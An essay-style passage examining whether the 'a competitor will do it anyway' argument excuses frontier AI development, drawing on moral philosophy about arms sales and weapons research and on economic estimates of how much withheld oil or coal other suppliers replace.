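# Does the AI race make "a competitor will" a better excuse than it was in earlier industries?

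## What does the "a competitor will" argument claim?

The competitor argument is the claim that a harmful or risky act is permissible, or less blameworthy, because a rival would otherwise do it. Arms exporters, fossil fuel producers, chemical makers and governments with nuclear weapons programmes have all used it. It is now also a common answer when people ask AI developers why they are building the technology if they believe it could be catastrophic.

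A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their models write software, run research projects and operate computers, and the companies are working towards "superintelligence", a system much smarter than any human, partly by having AI do the research that produces the next AI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), attributes the danger to how engineers make these systems. They repeat a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power, and nobody can fully describe the overall behaviour of the result. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what is right by human standards), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns,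 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Researchers outside the companies share the worry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

### Who makes the argument

Governments make this argument. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, noted that AI executives had been asking for outside restraint that week. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, placed the remark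 in the run-up to talks with Beijing, so it may have been partly bargaining. Bessent's later moves partly fit that reading. In October Washington was preparing to offer China a channel for AI emergencies, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. By November Bessent was describing a dialogue in which the two governments would share methods of testing models and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow down, as ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

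Companies also make this argument, and one has written it into policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. In an interview that Firstpost quoted, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

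For employees, the competitor may be another company or the next person to take the job. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working on model training there and at OpenAI, asked former colleagues in a post whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Revkin (2026) reprinted the post in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who still leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

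### Three versions

Kaplan's remark, the fear that Marks attributes to the companies, and Bessent's warning each express a different version of the argument. A fact that refutes one version may not refute another.

The no-difference version is the claim that the outcome will be the same whether or not I act. Kaplan's remark is close to it, and so is "it's happening anyway". Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026): if the technology is possible, somebody will invent it sooner or later. For the outcome really to be the same, rivals have to supply everything that the abstainer withholds, do just as much harm with it, and be no faster or more reckless for having the abstainer as a competitor. They also have to be prompt. "Sooner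 or later" hides a good deal here, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the same model arriving two years late is a different outcome. (Philosophers also dispute whether perfect replacement would make a harmful act permissible at all, which no fact about markets can settle.)

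In the worse-rival version of the argument, the outcome will be worse if I abstain, because whoever takes my place is less careful or less benign. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company gives this as one of several reasons for taking part. This version can hold even if rivals would only partly replace me, provided that they are bad enough. But it requires a real and lasting difference in conduct. A company that starts out more careful has to stay so under the pressure that made its rivals careless, and Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company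 to underinvest in safety.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2026) observes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that each American company believes that it alone would deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, so a company's opinion of its own character is weak evidence. Bengio's observation does not refute the worse-rival version of the argument, because two companies could both be better than a third.

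Bessent's statement is an example of the unacceptable-loss version, which claims that abstaining would leave me or my country at the mercy of the winner. Amodei gives a milder form when he writes that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A hostile winner would be bad enough even with impeccable safety practices, so this version doesn't assume that the rival is careless. The argument holds only if a lead in AI brings lasting power over those who come second, the rival would take the lead if we held back, and getting there first would leave us safe. Bengio denies the last condition. He thinks neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build such AI safely. If he is right, the first to finish may lose along with everyone else.

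The claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is also ambiguous. It may mean that China would carry on if the United States stopped alone, which is a reason against stopping alone. Or it may mean that China would carry on even under an agreement binding both countries. Only this second meaning is a reason against seeking a joint slowdown, and talks in which nobody offers to slow down cannot show whether it is true.

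Speakers often switch between versions of the argument, which makes it look better supported than it is. The no-difference and worse-rival versions cannot both be true of the same decision, because stopping cannot both change nothing and make things worse. If a defender answers doubts about whether a competitor would step in by pointing to reckless rivals, and then answers doubts about those rivals by pointing to China, they have changed the claim twice and still need to give evidence for each one.

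### Justification and excuse

Even when the facts are as claimed, they may justify the act or only excuse it. A justification shows that the act was right, while an excuse reduces the blame for an act that was still wrong. Someone who pulls down a neighbour's shed to stop a fire reaching the village has a justification. Someone who smuggles drugs because a gang has threatened his children has at best an excuse, because the smuggling was still wrong, though few people would blame him much for acting under duress. An honest but false belief can also excuse an act.

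The worse-rival version is naturally a justification, since it claims that the world is better off with the speaker in the contest. The no-difference version may be a weak justification (my choice caused no harm that would not have happened anyway) or a plea for leniency. Bessent's "can't" is the language of duress, which is an excuse, but he was defending a policy. An excuse doesn't help someone who is still deciding. A person can say afterwards that the pressure was too great, but a government or company choosing its course for next year needs a reason to think the course is right. Pachocki, who works in the industry, comes close to this point. He regards the need for defences against other people's AI as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but warns that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

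Pressure also excuses people less when they are to blame for being under it. Criminal courts commonly refuse the defence of duress to defendants who recklessly joined the gang that later threatened them. A company that entered the AI race knowing what competing would require seems to be in a similar position, but a government responding to a foreign programme that it did nothing to start does not.

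### When is a contest a race?

All three versions are more persuasive because of the word "race", which implies a claim about incentives. "Race" here means that going faster serves each party's own interest, given what the others do. Parties can hurry without being in a race. If each would do better to slow down even while the others hurry, then competition isn't forcing them to hurry, and they are making a mistake.

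Katja Grace, who led the earlier survey of AI researchers, argued in Time in 2023 that AI may be a case of this second kind. In a classic arms race, the side that builds faster can at least hope to win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case a side that rushes also loses. She compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person reasons that Bob might sprint for the riches and that he himself could sprint more carefully than Bob.

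In an invented example, two companies compete, and each can either be careful or sprint. Coming first is worth 100 to a company, and a catastrophe leaves both with 0. Each has an even chance of coming first if they move at the same speed, but if only one sprints, it always comes first. There is no catastrophe if both are careful. The table compares what a company can expect from care and from sprinting as the danger and the value of second place change.

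| Chance of catastrophe if one sprints / both sprint | Value of second place | If the rival is careful: care / sprint | If the rival sprints: care / sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 40 | 70 / 90 | 36 / 56 |
| 40% / 70% | 40 | 70 / 60 | 24 / 21 |
| 40% / 70% | 0 | 50 / 60 | 0 / 15 |

With the lower danger, sprinting is the better choice whatever the rival does, although each company ends up with 56 instead of the 70 it would get if both took care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see their own position this way. With the higher danger, taking care is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the companies are not in a race even if both hurry. If the danger stays high but coming second is as bad as the catastrophe, sprinting is again the better choice, and each company can expect 15 instead of the 50 it would get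 if both took care.

Bessent's view that nothing else matters if China leads belongs in the bottom row. A party that believes this has reason to move fast even when it knows that doing so is dangerous, and it will behave the same way if the belief is mistaken.

### How much difference one actor makes

The versions become easier to compare with a simple account of what one actor adds to the harm in the world:

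*net harm = own harm − (replacement rate × harm the replacement would do) + spur*

Harm here means expected harm, the size of a bad outcome multiplied by its probability. When one actor withholds something, the replacement rate is the share of it that others supply instead, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The middle term is that rate multiplied by the harm rivals would do if they replaced the actor completely. The spur is the extra harm an actor causes by pushing its rivals to compete harder, as when one company's new model leads another to cut its safety tests short.

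Suppose a company's own work does 10 units of harm, the replacement rate is 0.8 and the spur is 3. If the rivals are as harmful as the company, their replacement work would do 0.8 × 10 = 8 units of harm, so the net harm of taking part is 10 − 8 + 3 = 5. That is half of what a critic would count by looking at the company alone, but well above the zero net harm in the no-difference version. If the rivals are twice as harmful, their replacement work would do 0.8 × 20 = 16, and the net harm is 10 − 16 + 3 = −3, which means that taking part reduces harm.

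With equally harmful rivals, the no-difference version therefore holds only when the replacement rate is 1 and the spur is 0. Full replacement with a spur of 3 still gives a net harm of 3. The worse-rival version depends on how much worse the rivals are, which its users seldom mention. With these figures, rivals must be more than about 1.6 times as harmful for taking part to reduce total harm. Even if rivals are twice as harmful, taking part no longer reduces harm once the replacement rate falls to 0.65 or the spur rises to 6.

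This sum depends on the industry. The number of actors able to do the work affects the replacement rate, because a buyer turned away by one of fifty suppliers can try forty-nine others. The speed of diffusion, meaning how quickly a capability spreads from those who first had it to others, also affects that rate, because a rival who needs ten years to catch up replaces very little in the meantime. The danger of the race determines the size of the spur. The spur may be close to zero if hurrying costs only money, but it could outweigh the other terms if hurried work can cause a disaster for everyone.

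The spur can also be negative, if a careful participant leads its rivals to adopt better practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has aimed for it from the beginning. At a spur of −3, the company with equally harmful rivals has a net harm of −1, so the result depends heavily on the spur, whose sign is disputed.

The loss from abstaining depends on the size of the prize, and the unacceptable-loss version of the argument weighs that loss against the net harm. If the middle term already includes the harm done by a victorious rival, that harm is counted twice when it is also included in the loss from abstaining. The argument also fails if the loss falls on people whose loss can't offset a danger to outsiders. Investors may care very much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but Grace remarks in her Time essay that it may hardly matter to most people.

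The four features can affect the replacement rate in opposite directions. An industry with a few capable firms would have a low replacement rate if its methods stayed secret, and a high one if competitors could copy them within months.

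## If a rival would do the same harm, may you do it?

Suppose that equally harmful rivals are certain to replace whatever one actor withholds, and that the actor's taking part doesn't spur them on. Taking part then adds no net harm. Whether it is permissible depends on what matters morally besides the total amount of harm.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this question in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover called this the argument from no difference. People were using it at the time to defend British arms sales to apartheid South Africa. A contract killer or the chief torturer of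 the South African police could use it too, since somebody else can always be found for such work. Few people would accept the argument from a torturer, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with it.

Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best available result, can reply that torture is wrong no matter who else would do it. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, find it harder to reply, because the same weapons will exist whether or not the scientist takes the job.

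Glover thinks the familiar response "What if everybody did the same?" fails because, as the philosopher David Lyons argued, the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But the scientist's policy is to take the job only when an equally qualified colleague would otherwise take it, and if everybody followed that policy, nothing would change. We can insist on leaving the colleague out of the description, but then following the test can be disastrous. For example, a state that ignored how other states would respond might disarm alone and be annihilated.

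People who say they make no difference often make a very small one. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, even if his effect on any one person is imperceptible. By the same reasoning, a firm that adds one percent to a regime's arsenal cannot treat its contribution as nothing. The case is different if a rival would supply everything the firm refused to, because refusing would then leave the arsenal the same size.

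Glover finds side effects a more promising reason to refuse. The scientist might find more useful research to do. His refusal might make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to keep up a pretence for years, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life. Small influences can also grow through what Glover calls spirals, as when each person who abandons a currency weakens confidence in it and so leads others to abandon it.

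These side effects remain even if another scientist takes the job, so they can settle the question even when the same weapons get made. But they don't always favour refusal, since the scientist may have no influence, a large family and little hope of any other job. If the side effects don't give the scientist enough reason to refuse, Glover accepts the argument, though he adds that it may sometimes be better not to publish that conclusion.

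### George, Jim and the jellybeans

Bernard Williams had already described a scientist in this position in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but his health is poor and he can't find work. He and his wife have small children, and her job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist uses the worse-rival version of the argument, that if George refuses, the post will go to a man with no such scruples who would push the research along with greater zeal.

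In Williams's other case, Jim is on a botanical expedition when he comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

Utilitarians, the consequentialists who want to maximise happiness, would say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thinks they are wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but that even Jim's answer is not obvious. In his view, they leave out that each of us is specially responsible for what he does himself. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills twenty people, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments that give his life its direction. Williams says that demanding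 he drop it because of another chemist's plans attacks his integrity.

Jim has a better case than George because the people in danger gain from what he does and want him to do it. The man he shoots also loses nothing, since Pedro would have killed him anyway. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, James Christensen (2020) changes the story to show how much this second fact matters. Suppose the captain offered to spare the villagers if Jim killed somebody in the next village, whom the captain had no plan to kill. Many deontologists who would let Jim shoot in the original case would forbid it here. So even people who don't judge acts by outcomes alone give some weight to whether the harm would have happened anyway.

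But that fact alone is not enough. Christensen reports philosopher Victor Tadros's variant, in which the soldier intends to kill only one villager. If Jim does it instead, the soldier will give him some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off and Jim is slightly better off, so judged by outcomes alone, the killing is a small improvement. Tadros still says it is "surely wrong", and it is hard to disagree.

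Perhaps the killing seems so bad only because jellybeans are trivial. Suppose the soldier instead offers medicine without which Jim's daughter will die. Many people would hesitate to condemn Jim, and some would say he acted rightly, since he saved his daughter and nobody died who would otherwise have lived. Yet he would still be killing a man who had not agreed to it, for the sake of his own family. Desperate need gives him at least a strong excuse, but it is much less clear that it justifies the killing. George's need is also real, though less extreme, and the future victims of the weapons get nothing from his salary and benefit, at most, from slower research.

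The cases also differ in intention. Jim has to bring about the villager's death to get his jellybeans. Many arms exporters, as Christensen points out, want only to be paid. Such an exporter's plan would succeed even if rebels blew up the weapons just after delivery. If it is worse to use a harm as a means than to foresee it as a side effect, he is easier to defend than Jim. He still needs some further defence, because he has handed weapons to people he expects to use them on the innocent. The distinction doesn't help George much, because his job is to make the weapons work.

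### Is it self-indulgent to refuse?

Critics often complain that people who refuse care more about keeping their own hands clean than about anybody else. The complaint is powerful against Jim, because nineteen more people would die if he refused. Williams replies that calling Jim squeamish doesn't add a new consideration. It encourages him to treat his revulsion as just an unpleasant feeling, which would count for almost nothing against nineteen lives. But Jim may regard his revulsion as a sign that the killing is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show whether he is right.

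Glover thinks this reply has serious limits. People can examine a moral feeling and set it aside without losing their integrity, as an atheist does when he still feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday mornings. Glover calls the view he opposes the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. He answers it with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An old woman is in a lake of fire, and her guardian angel starts to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot the villager, but still thinks the man decides wrongly.

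Both philosophers are arguing about a case in which refusal makes things worse. If a rival would do exactly the same harm, the complaint about keeping one's hands clean loses most of its force, because refusing leaves the victims no worse off. Anyone who defends taking part by saying it makes no difference to the victims has to accept this. Only the refuser and his dependants lose by his refusal. George's wife and children therefore have a fair objection, and so do workers who would lose their jobs if an arms factory turned away its customers.

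So the argument from no difference can at most remove an objection to doing the harmful thing. The reason to do it must come from somewhere else, and is usually the money to be made.

### Who keeps the gain?

Christensen briefly sketches an objection to profiting from harm that would happen anyway. Someone who sells weapons to an oppressive regime, arguing that it would get them anyway, treats the victims' helplessness as a business opportunity. Funeral directors also profit from death, but they do it by easing grief. Christensen calls the arms seller's profit from supplying the means of killing "sheer exploitation".

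Matthew Rendall (2015), in *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference*, develops a similar objection in terms that a consequentialist can accept. His subject is the claim that rich countries need not cut their carbon emissions because the emissions would only move to poorer countries. Rendall doubts that all of them would move, but grants it for the sake of argument. He even grants that the rich countries might be justified in continuing to emit, and George in taking the job. They go wrong, in his view, when they keep everything they earn by it. Their benefits come from an injustice to other people, and to hold on to such benefits is unjust enrichment, even for someone who made nobody worse off. (A person who inherits a stolen painting did not steal it, but that doesn't entitle her to keep it.)

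Rendall argues that George should give up enough of his gains to leave him only as well off as he would be in his next-best permissible option, or modestly better off. If the laboratory pays 50,000 a year and the best harmless job open to him pays 30,000, he owes 20,000 or somewhat less, which he could spend on lobbying against chemical warfare. Rendall does not ask for the whole salary because George would then turn down the job, and the more zealous chemist would take it, speed up the research and give up nothing. Similarly, a rich country would compare how well off it is with how well off it would be if it emitted only its fair share, and could spend the difference on clean energy research or on helping poorer countries cut their emissions.

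The argument from no difference does not apply to this duty. The other chemist would have kept the money, so what George does with it can change the outcome.

The duty does depend on a disputed idea of fairness. Glover denies that it is unfair to skip voting when one's party will win anyway. Someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, he argues, but someone who doesn't vote makes no extra work for other voters. On this view, an act is unfair only if it adds to someone else's burden. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on his paper, objects that people who care about fairness think unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. Rendall's argument depends on this objection. He argues that many consequentialists already accept it, since they think an outcome is worse when some people enjoy more than their fair share of its benefits.

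Rendall also has to say who is owed the gains. Robert Huseby, whose criticism he discusses, imagines that emissions cause a famine in the Sahel while an invasion causes one in Congo, where the same aid would save more lives. If the emitters have not made the Sahel any worse off, it is hard to see why its people should come first. Rendall largely concedes the point and allows that the money could go to other innocent victims, including those of natural disasters. That brings the duty close to the ordinary duty of the rich to help the poor. He distinguishes the two by arguing that otherwise a rich country with high emissions would owe no more than an equally rich one with low emissions, which seems unfair and would give the first country no incentive to change.

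A further objection is that George is free to refuse the job, so he should also be free to take it and keep the money, since the result is no worse. Rendall answers that people would be miserable if morality dictated their choice of work, so a good moral code lets them turn jobs down, but letting them keep the profits of harmful jobs has no comparable benefit. This argument concerns which general rules work best, so it won't persuade a consequentialist who judges every act separately. But that consequentialist would probably ask George to give away more, since the money could do more good elsewhere.

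Rendall's account explains what is wrong with keeping the money better than it explains what may be wrong with earning it. Suppose Jim kills the villager and gives the jellybeans to the dead man's children. The killing seems no more acceptable than if he had kept the jellybeans.

### Harming people together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit offers a way to condemn the act itself. He describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we consider only the effects of each act separately, neither shooter did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

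To avoid including every bystander, he limits the set to the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In another case, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y, who knows this, saves someone else's life in a way that unavoidably kills the dying man instantly and painlessly. The man would have lived if X alone had acted differently, so X is the whole group, and Y has done nothing wrong.

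Parfit's test works quite well for polluters. If each of two countries will burn whatever fuel the other leaves, neither can prevent the damage alone, but the two of them could, so they harm the victims together. The test works less well for arms sellers. A regime could spare its victims simply by not attacking them, so the regime alone is the smallest group, which excludes the sellers just as it excludes Y. That seems much too lenient on the sellers. The waiting rival is also a problem for the test. In the shooting, both people fire, whereas a rival seller need do nothing unless the first one withdraws. A rival who has made the regime an offer could have acted differently by not making it, but if he is merely the sort of person who would sell, it is strange to say that he has joined in harming anybody. Parfit has shown that "it would have happened anyway" is not always a defence, but to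 judge replaceable sellers we also need to explain what is wrong with being an accomplice.

Parfit also claims that someone who has done the best he could on his own may still have failed to do what he ought, if he belonged to a group that could have done better and he could have persuaded it. Rendall credits Frank Jackson with a similar point: when a person does harm that others would otherwise have done, we can blame her if she could have dissuaded them. So "someone else will do it" can excuse a person only if nothing she could do, including arguing with the others, would stop them. A famous scientist or a major exporting country can seldom be confident of that. If speaking up would have kept the rival out, they were certain to be replaced only because they stayed silent.

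George has no such influence, since Rendall stipulates that nothing George says will stop the other chemist, so the point has no force in his case. Even for people who do have influence, it doesn't always rule out the harmful act, because a person might honestly try to dissuade the others, fail, and then face the original choice. How far people must go in organising others is a separate question.

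### What the seller knows and what the victims see

Unlike George and Jim, real sellers have to find out what will happen if they refuse. Christensen calls the no-difference version the inconsequence argument when politicians use it to defend arms sales to oppressive or aggressive regimes. One of his examples is a British foreign secretary's defence of tear gas sales to Hong Kong. In its retrospective form, the argument is that the sale was permissible because it made no difference. In its prospective form, the argument is that the sale was permissible because the seller had good reason beforehand to expect that it would make none. A minister who speaks after the sale may be using either form.

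Two of Christensen's invented cases show the weakness of the retrospective form. In Evidence, the seller has seen strong signs that no other supplier is offering the same weapons in the same quantities or at the same price. He sells anyway, and it later turns out that others were offering them. In Ignorance, the evidence correctly shows that the sale will make no difference, but the responsible official never looked at it. No victim is worse off in either case, but in Evidence that was luck, since the seller took what looked like a serious risk with other people's lives.

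The official in Ignorance was careless. She should have presumed the worst, because people buy weapons to affect others and usually choose a supplier for better price or quality. Consequentialists who judge acts purely by their results may be unable to condemn either sale, but those who judge acts by how the person decided can condemn both.

The prospective form avoids these problems, but to use it the seller must know what the other suppliers have, how much of it, when they could deliver and at what price, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. A cheaper sale makes a difference even if the weapons are identical, because the regime can spend what it saves on more of them. A government that licenses unlimited sales over several years without recording their value cannot justifiably claim that they make no difference. Rendall adds that sellers have reason to distrust their own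 judgement, because people easily persuade themselves that whatever profits them is also for the best.

Suppose a seller knows that the regime will have exactly the same weapons whether or not the sale goes ahead. Christensen argues that the victims can still be worse off. He distinguishes conditional exporters, who would sell only if they expected the sale to make no difference, from unconditional exporters, who would sell regardless. The victims can't tell which kind an exporter is, and they have little reason to give the benefit of the doubt to someone who is arming their oppressor. They will reasonably take the sale as a sign that their lives count for very little, and that insult hurts them, which Christensen calls an expressed harm.

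One country's arms sale takes the place of another's, but each government's offer is a separate insult to a regime's victims. If five governments offer the regime weapons and invite its officials to their arms fairs, the victims bear five insults instead of one, so the replacement rate for this kind of harm is zero.

Christensen has shown that a sale can make a difference even when the number of weapons stays the same, but the difference may be small. An insult is minor compared with being shot, and he accepts that it would not be decisive if the sale also did some good. There is also no insult if the victims never hear about the sale. Christensen replies that we have separate reasons to want the arms trade in the open, such as rooting out corruption. Those are good reasons to object to secrecy, but a secret sale still doesn't insult the victims. Christensen's objection hardly applies to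 George, since the future victims of a laboratory are unlikely to know who worked there.

He does allow that an exporter might cancel the insult by sharing the profits with the victims. Britain, for example, could have given much of its tear gas revenue to Hong Kong's democracy movement. This is close to what Rendall would require, though Rendall thinks the seller owes the money whether or not anybody feels insulted.

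### When the argument survives

For a consequentialist, complete replacement can justify a harmful act, but only if the agent has good evidence that others would do the same harm, cannot talk them out of it, and has counted the side effects, including the loss of his own voice as a critic. Even then, he must separately justify profiting from the act. Deontologists will require a further justification. Jim has one in the original story, because the people in danger benefit from his act and ask him to do it. When no such justification is available, the jellybeans case is a strong reason to deny that replacement can justify direct killing. It is weaker evidence about less direct contributions, such as selling a product with many harmless uses, where the seller neither intends the harm nor carries it out.

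The argument works better as an excuse. An official who studied the evidence carefully and concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that other suppliers would step in deserves less blame than one who didn't care. George likewise deserves less blame than a comfortable chemist who takes the same job for a bigger house. His excuse is stronger if someone else would have taken the job, because it is harsh to blame a man for declining a sacrifice that would have hurt his children and helped nobody.

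An arms exporter who would have sold the weapons even if his refusal could have saved lives can't excuse himself by saying that a rival would have sold them anyway. At best, he can say he was lucky that his sale made no difference. People who never looked at the evidence on whether a rival would do the same harm are in much the same position. Those who could have stopped their rivals with a serious effort, but didn't try, can't even claim that the harm was bound to happen.

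## Did others really replace the arms or fuel one seller withheld?

A minister or a mining company has to show that a rival will step in, which philosophers can assume. The no-difference version of the argument should fit arms and fossil fuels, because both have many suppliers.

### Tear gas and fighter planes

In September 2014 the Hong Kong police fired tear gas at pro-democracy protesters, who posted photographs of what looked like grenades from the British manufacturer Chemring. The Campaign Against Arms Trade counted six British licences for tear gas exports to Hong Kong since 2010, worth £180,000 in total (*UK must end all tear gas sales to Hong Kong*, 2014). Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, thought the origin of the gas hardly mattered. "CS gas is available from large numbers of sources around the world," he said, adding that Hong Kong could buy it from the United States (quoted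 in Christensen).

According to International Business Times' *Hong Kong Protests*, Chemring promised to review its sales policy and the British government promised to review its licensing. The Peninsula reported in *UK won't block sales of tear gas to Hong Kong* (2014) that by November ministers had decided to leave the one current licence in force. In July 2015 they issued an open licence for unlimited quantities of tear gas and other riot-control equipment. Britain stopped granting new licences of this kind during the 2019 protests and imposed an embargo in 2020, after China passed its new security law.

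Hammond was probably right about the gas itself. CS gas is an old, standard product, and a police force that spent £180,000 over about four years could easily have ordered elsewhere. Christensen notes that an extra firm in the market can drive prices down. That effect must be slight for a small order of tear gas, though it could be large for aircraft or submarines, which few countries make.

People also defended British arms sales to apartheid South Africa by saying that a competitor would make them instead. When Britain stopped new sales in 1964, France became the country's main supplier, selling it Mirage fighters and submarines, which supports that argument. But after the UN Security Council made an arms embargo compulsory for all member states in 1977, replacement became slower and worse. South Africa expanded its own arms industry and bought some equipment covertly, but it could not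 buy a new generation of foreign fighters and spent years rebuilding its old Mirages. Britain's withdrawal had achieved little because France was willing to sell similar weapons, and the embargo achieved more because it bound France too.

### The "drug dealer's defence"

Australian environmentalists use the phrase "the drug dealer's defence" for the fossil fuel industry's argument that if it doesn't sell its coal, someone else will. *Coast And Country Leads Court Challenge To Coal Industry's 'Drug Dealers Defence'* (New Matilda, 2016) used the phrase in covering a dispute over a Queensland mine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese goes further, arguing that other countries would replace Australian resources with dirtier ones and global emissions would rise.

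The defence works rather well for actual drug dealers, according to The Conversation's *Why the drug dealer’s defence doesn’t work for exporting coal*. Street dealing takes little skill and pays more than the minimum wage, so when the police arrest one dealer, another soon takes over. But costs differ a good deal between coal mines. Australian mines that produce coking coal, which is used to make steel, are mostly cheap to run, so whoever replaces one of them will probably need a higher price. Customers buy less at that price, so other mines replace only some of the missing coal and less is burned overall.

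### How much of a withheld barrel comes back

Economists can calculate how much of the missing fuel other sellers replace and how much goes unburned. They use elasticities, which measure how strongly a quantity responds to price. If producers pump 0.6 percent more oil when the price rises by 1 percent, the elasticity of supply is 0.6. If consumers buy 0.3 percent less after the same rise, the elasticity of demand is −0.3.

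Suppose the world burns 100 million barrels of oil a day and one country withholds 0.9 million of them, or 0.9 percent. The price rises until extra supply and lower consumption close the gap. If each 1 percent rise in price leads other producers to add 0.6 percent and consumers to cut 0.3 percent, the price rises by 1 percent. Other producers then supply 0.6 million more barrels a day, replacing two thirds of the withheld oil, and consumption falls by 0.3 million barrels a day.

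The same steps work for any small gap. The price rises by the gap divided by the sum of the two elasticities (ignoring the minus sign on demand), and other producers respond to that rise according to their own elasticity. The size of the gap cancels out, which leaves:

*replacement rate = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand without its minus sign)*

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive this formula for oil without assuming a competitive market. The rate reaches 1 only if consumers buy the same amount at any price or other producers would expand without limit at the present price. Neither is plausible for oil. The rate is 0 if other producers cannot expand.

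### Estimates for oil

Nobody can observe the replacement directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer somewhere else pumps half a barrel more in response, no record connects the two. Every published figure therefore comes from a model and depends on the elasticities used in that model.

Prest and colleagues gathered 21 estimates of how oil demand responds to price over the long run, which average −0.33, and nine for supply, which average 0.42. The formula gives a replacement rate of 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.33), or 56 percent. Drawing pairs of estimates at random 10,000 times gave almost the same average. The most extreme pairs imply rates of 32 and 82 percent. The researchers had discarded a few outliers as implausible, including a demand estimate of −0.04. Putting it back would raise the top of the range to about 93 percent, close to full replacement, but that figure assumes that consumers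 barely respond to price.

The same formula applies when a project adds oil to the market. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute used a simple market model to study Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline for oil from Canada's tar sands. *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure* (Davis, 2014) reports their finding that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels, so only 0.4 barrels would displace other oil. They estimated that the pipeline would add between almost nothing and 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The US State Department, which left out the effect on world oil prices, had estimated 1 to 27 million. Erickson and Lazarus's range is wide because nobody knew how much the pipeline would increase production. If the oil would have travelled by rail anyway,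 the pipeline would have added little.

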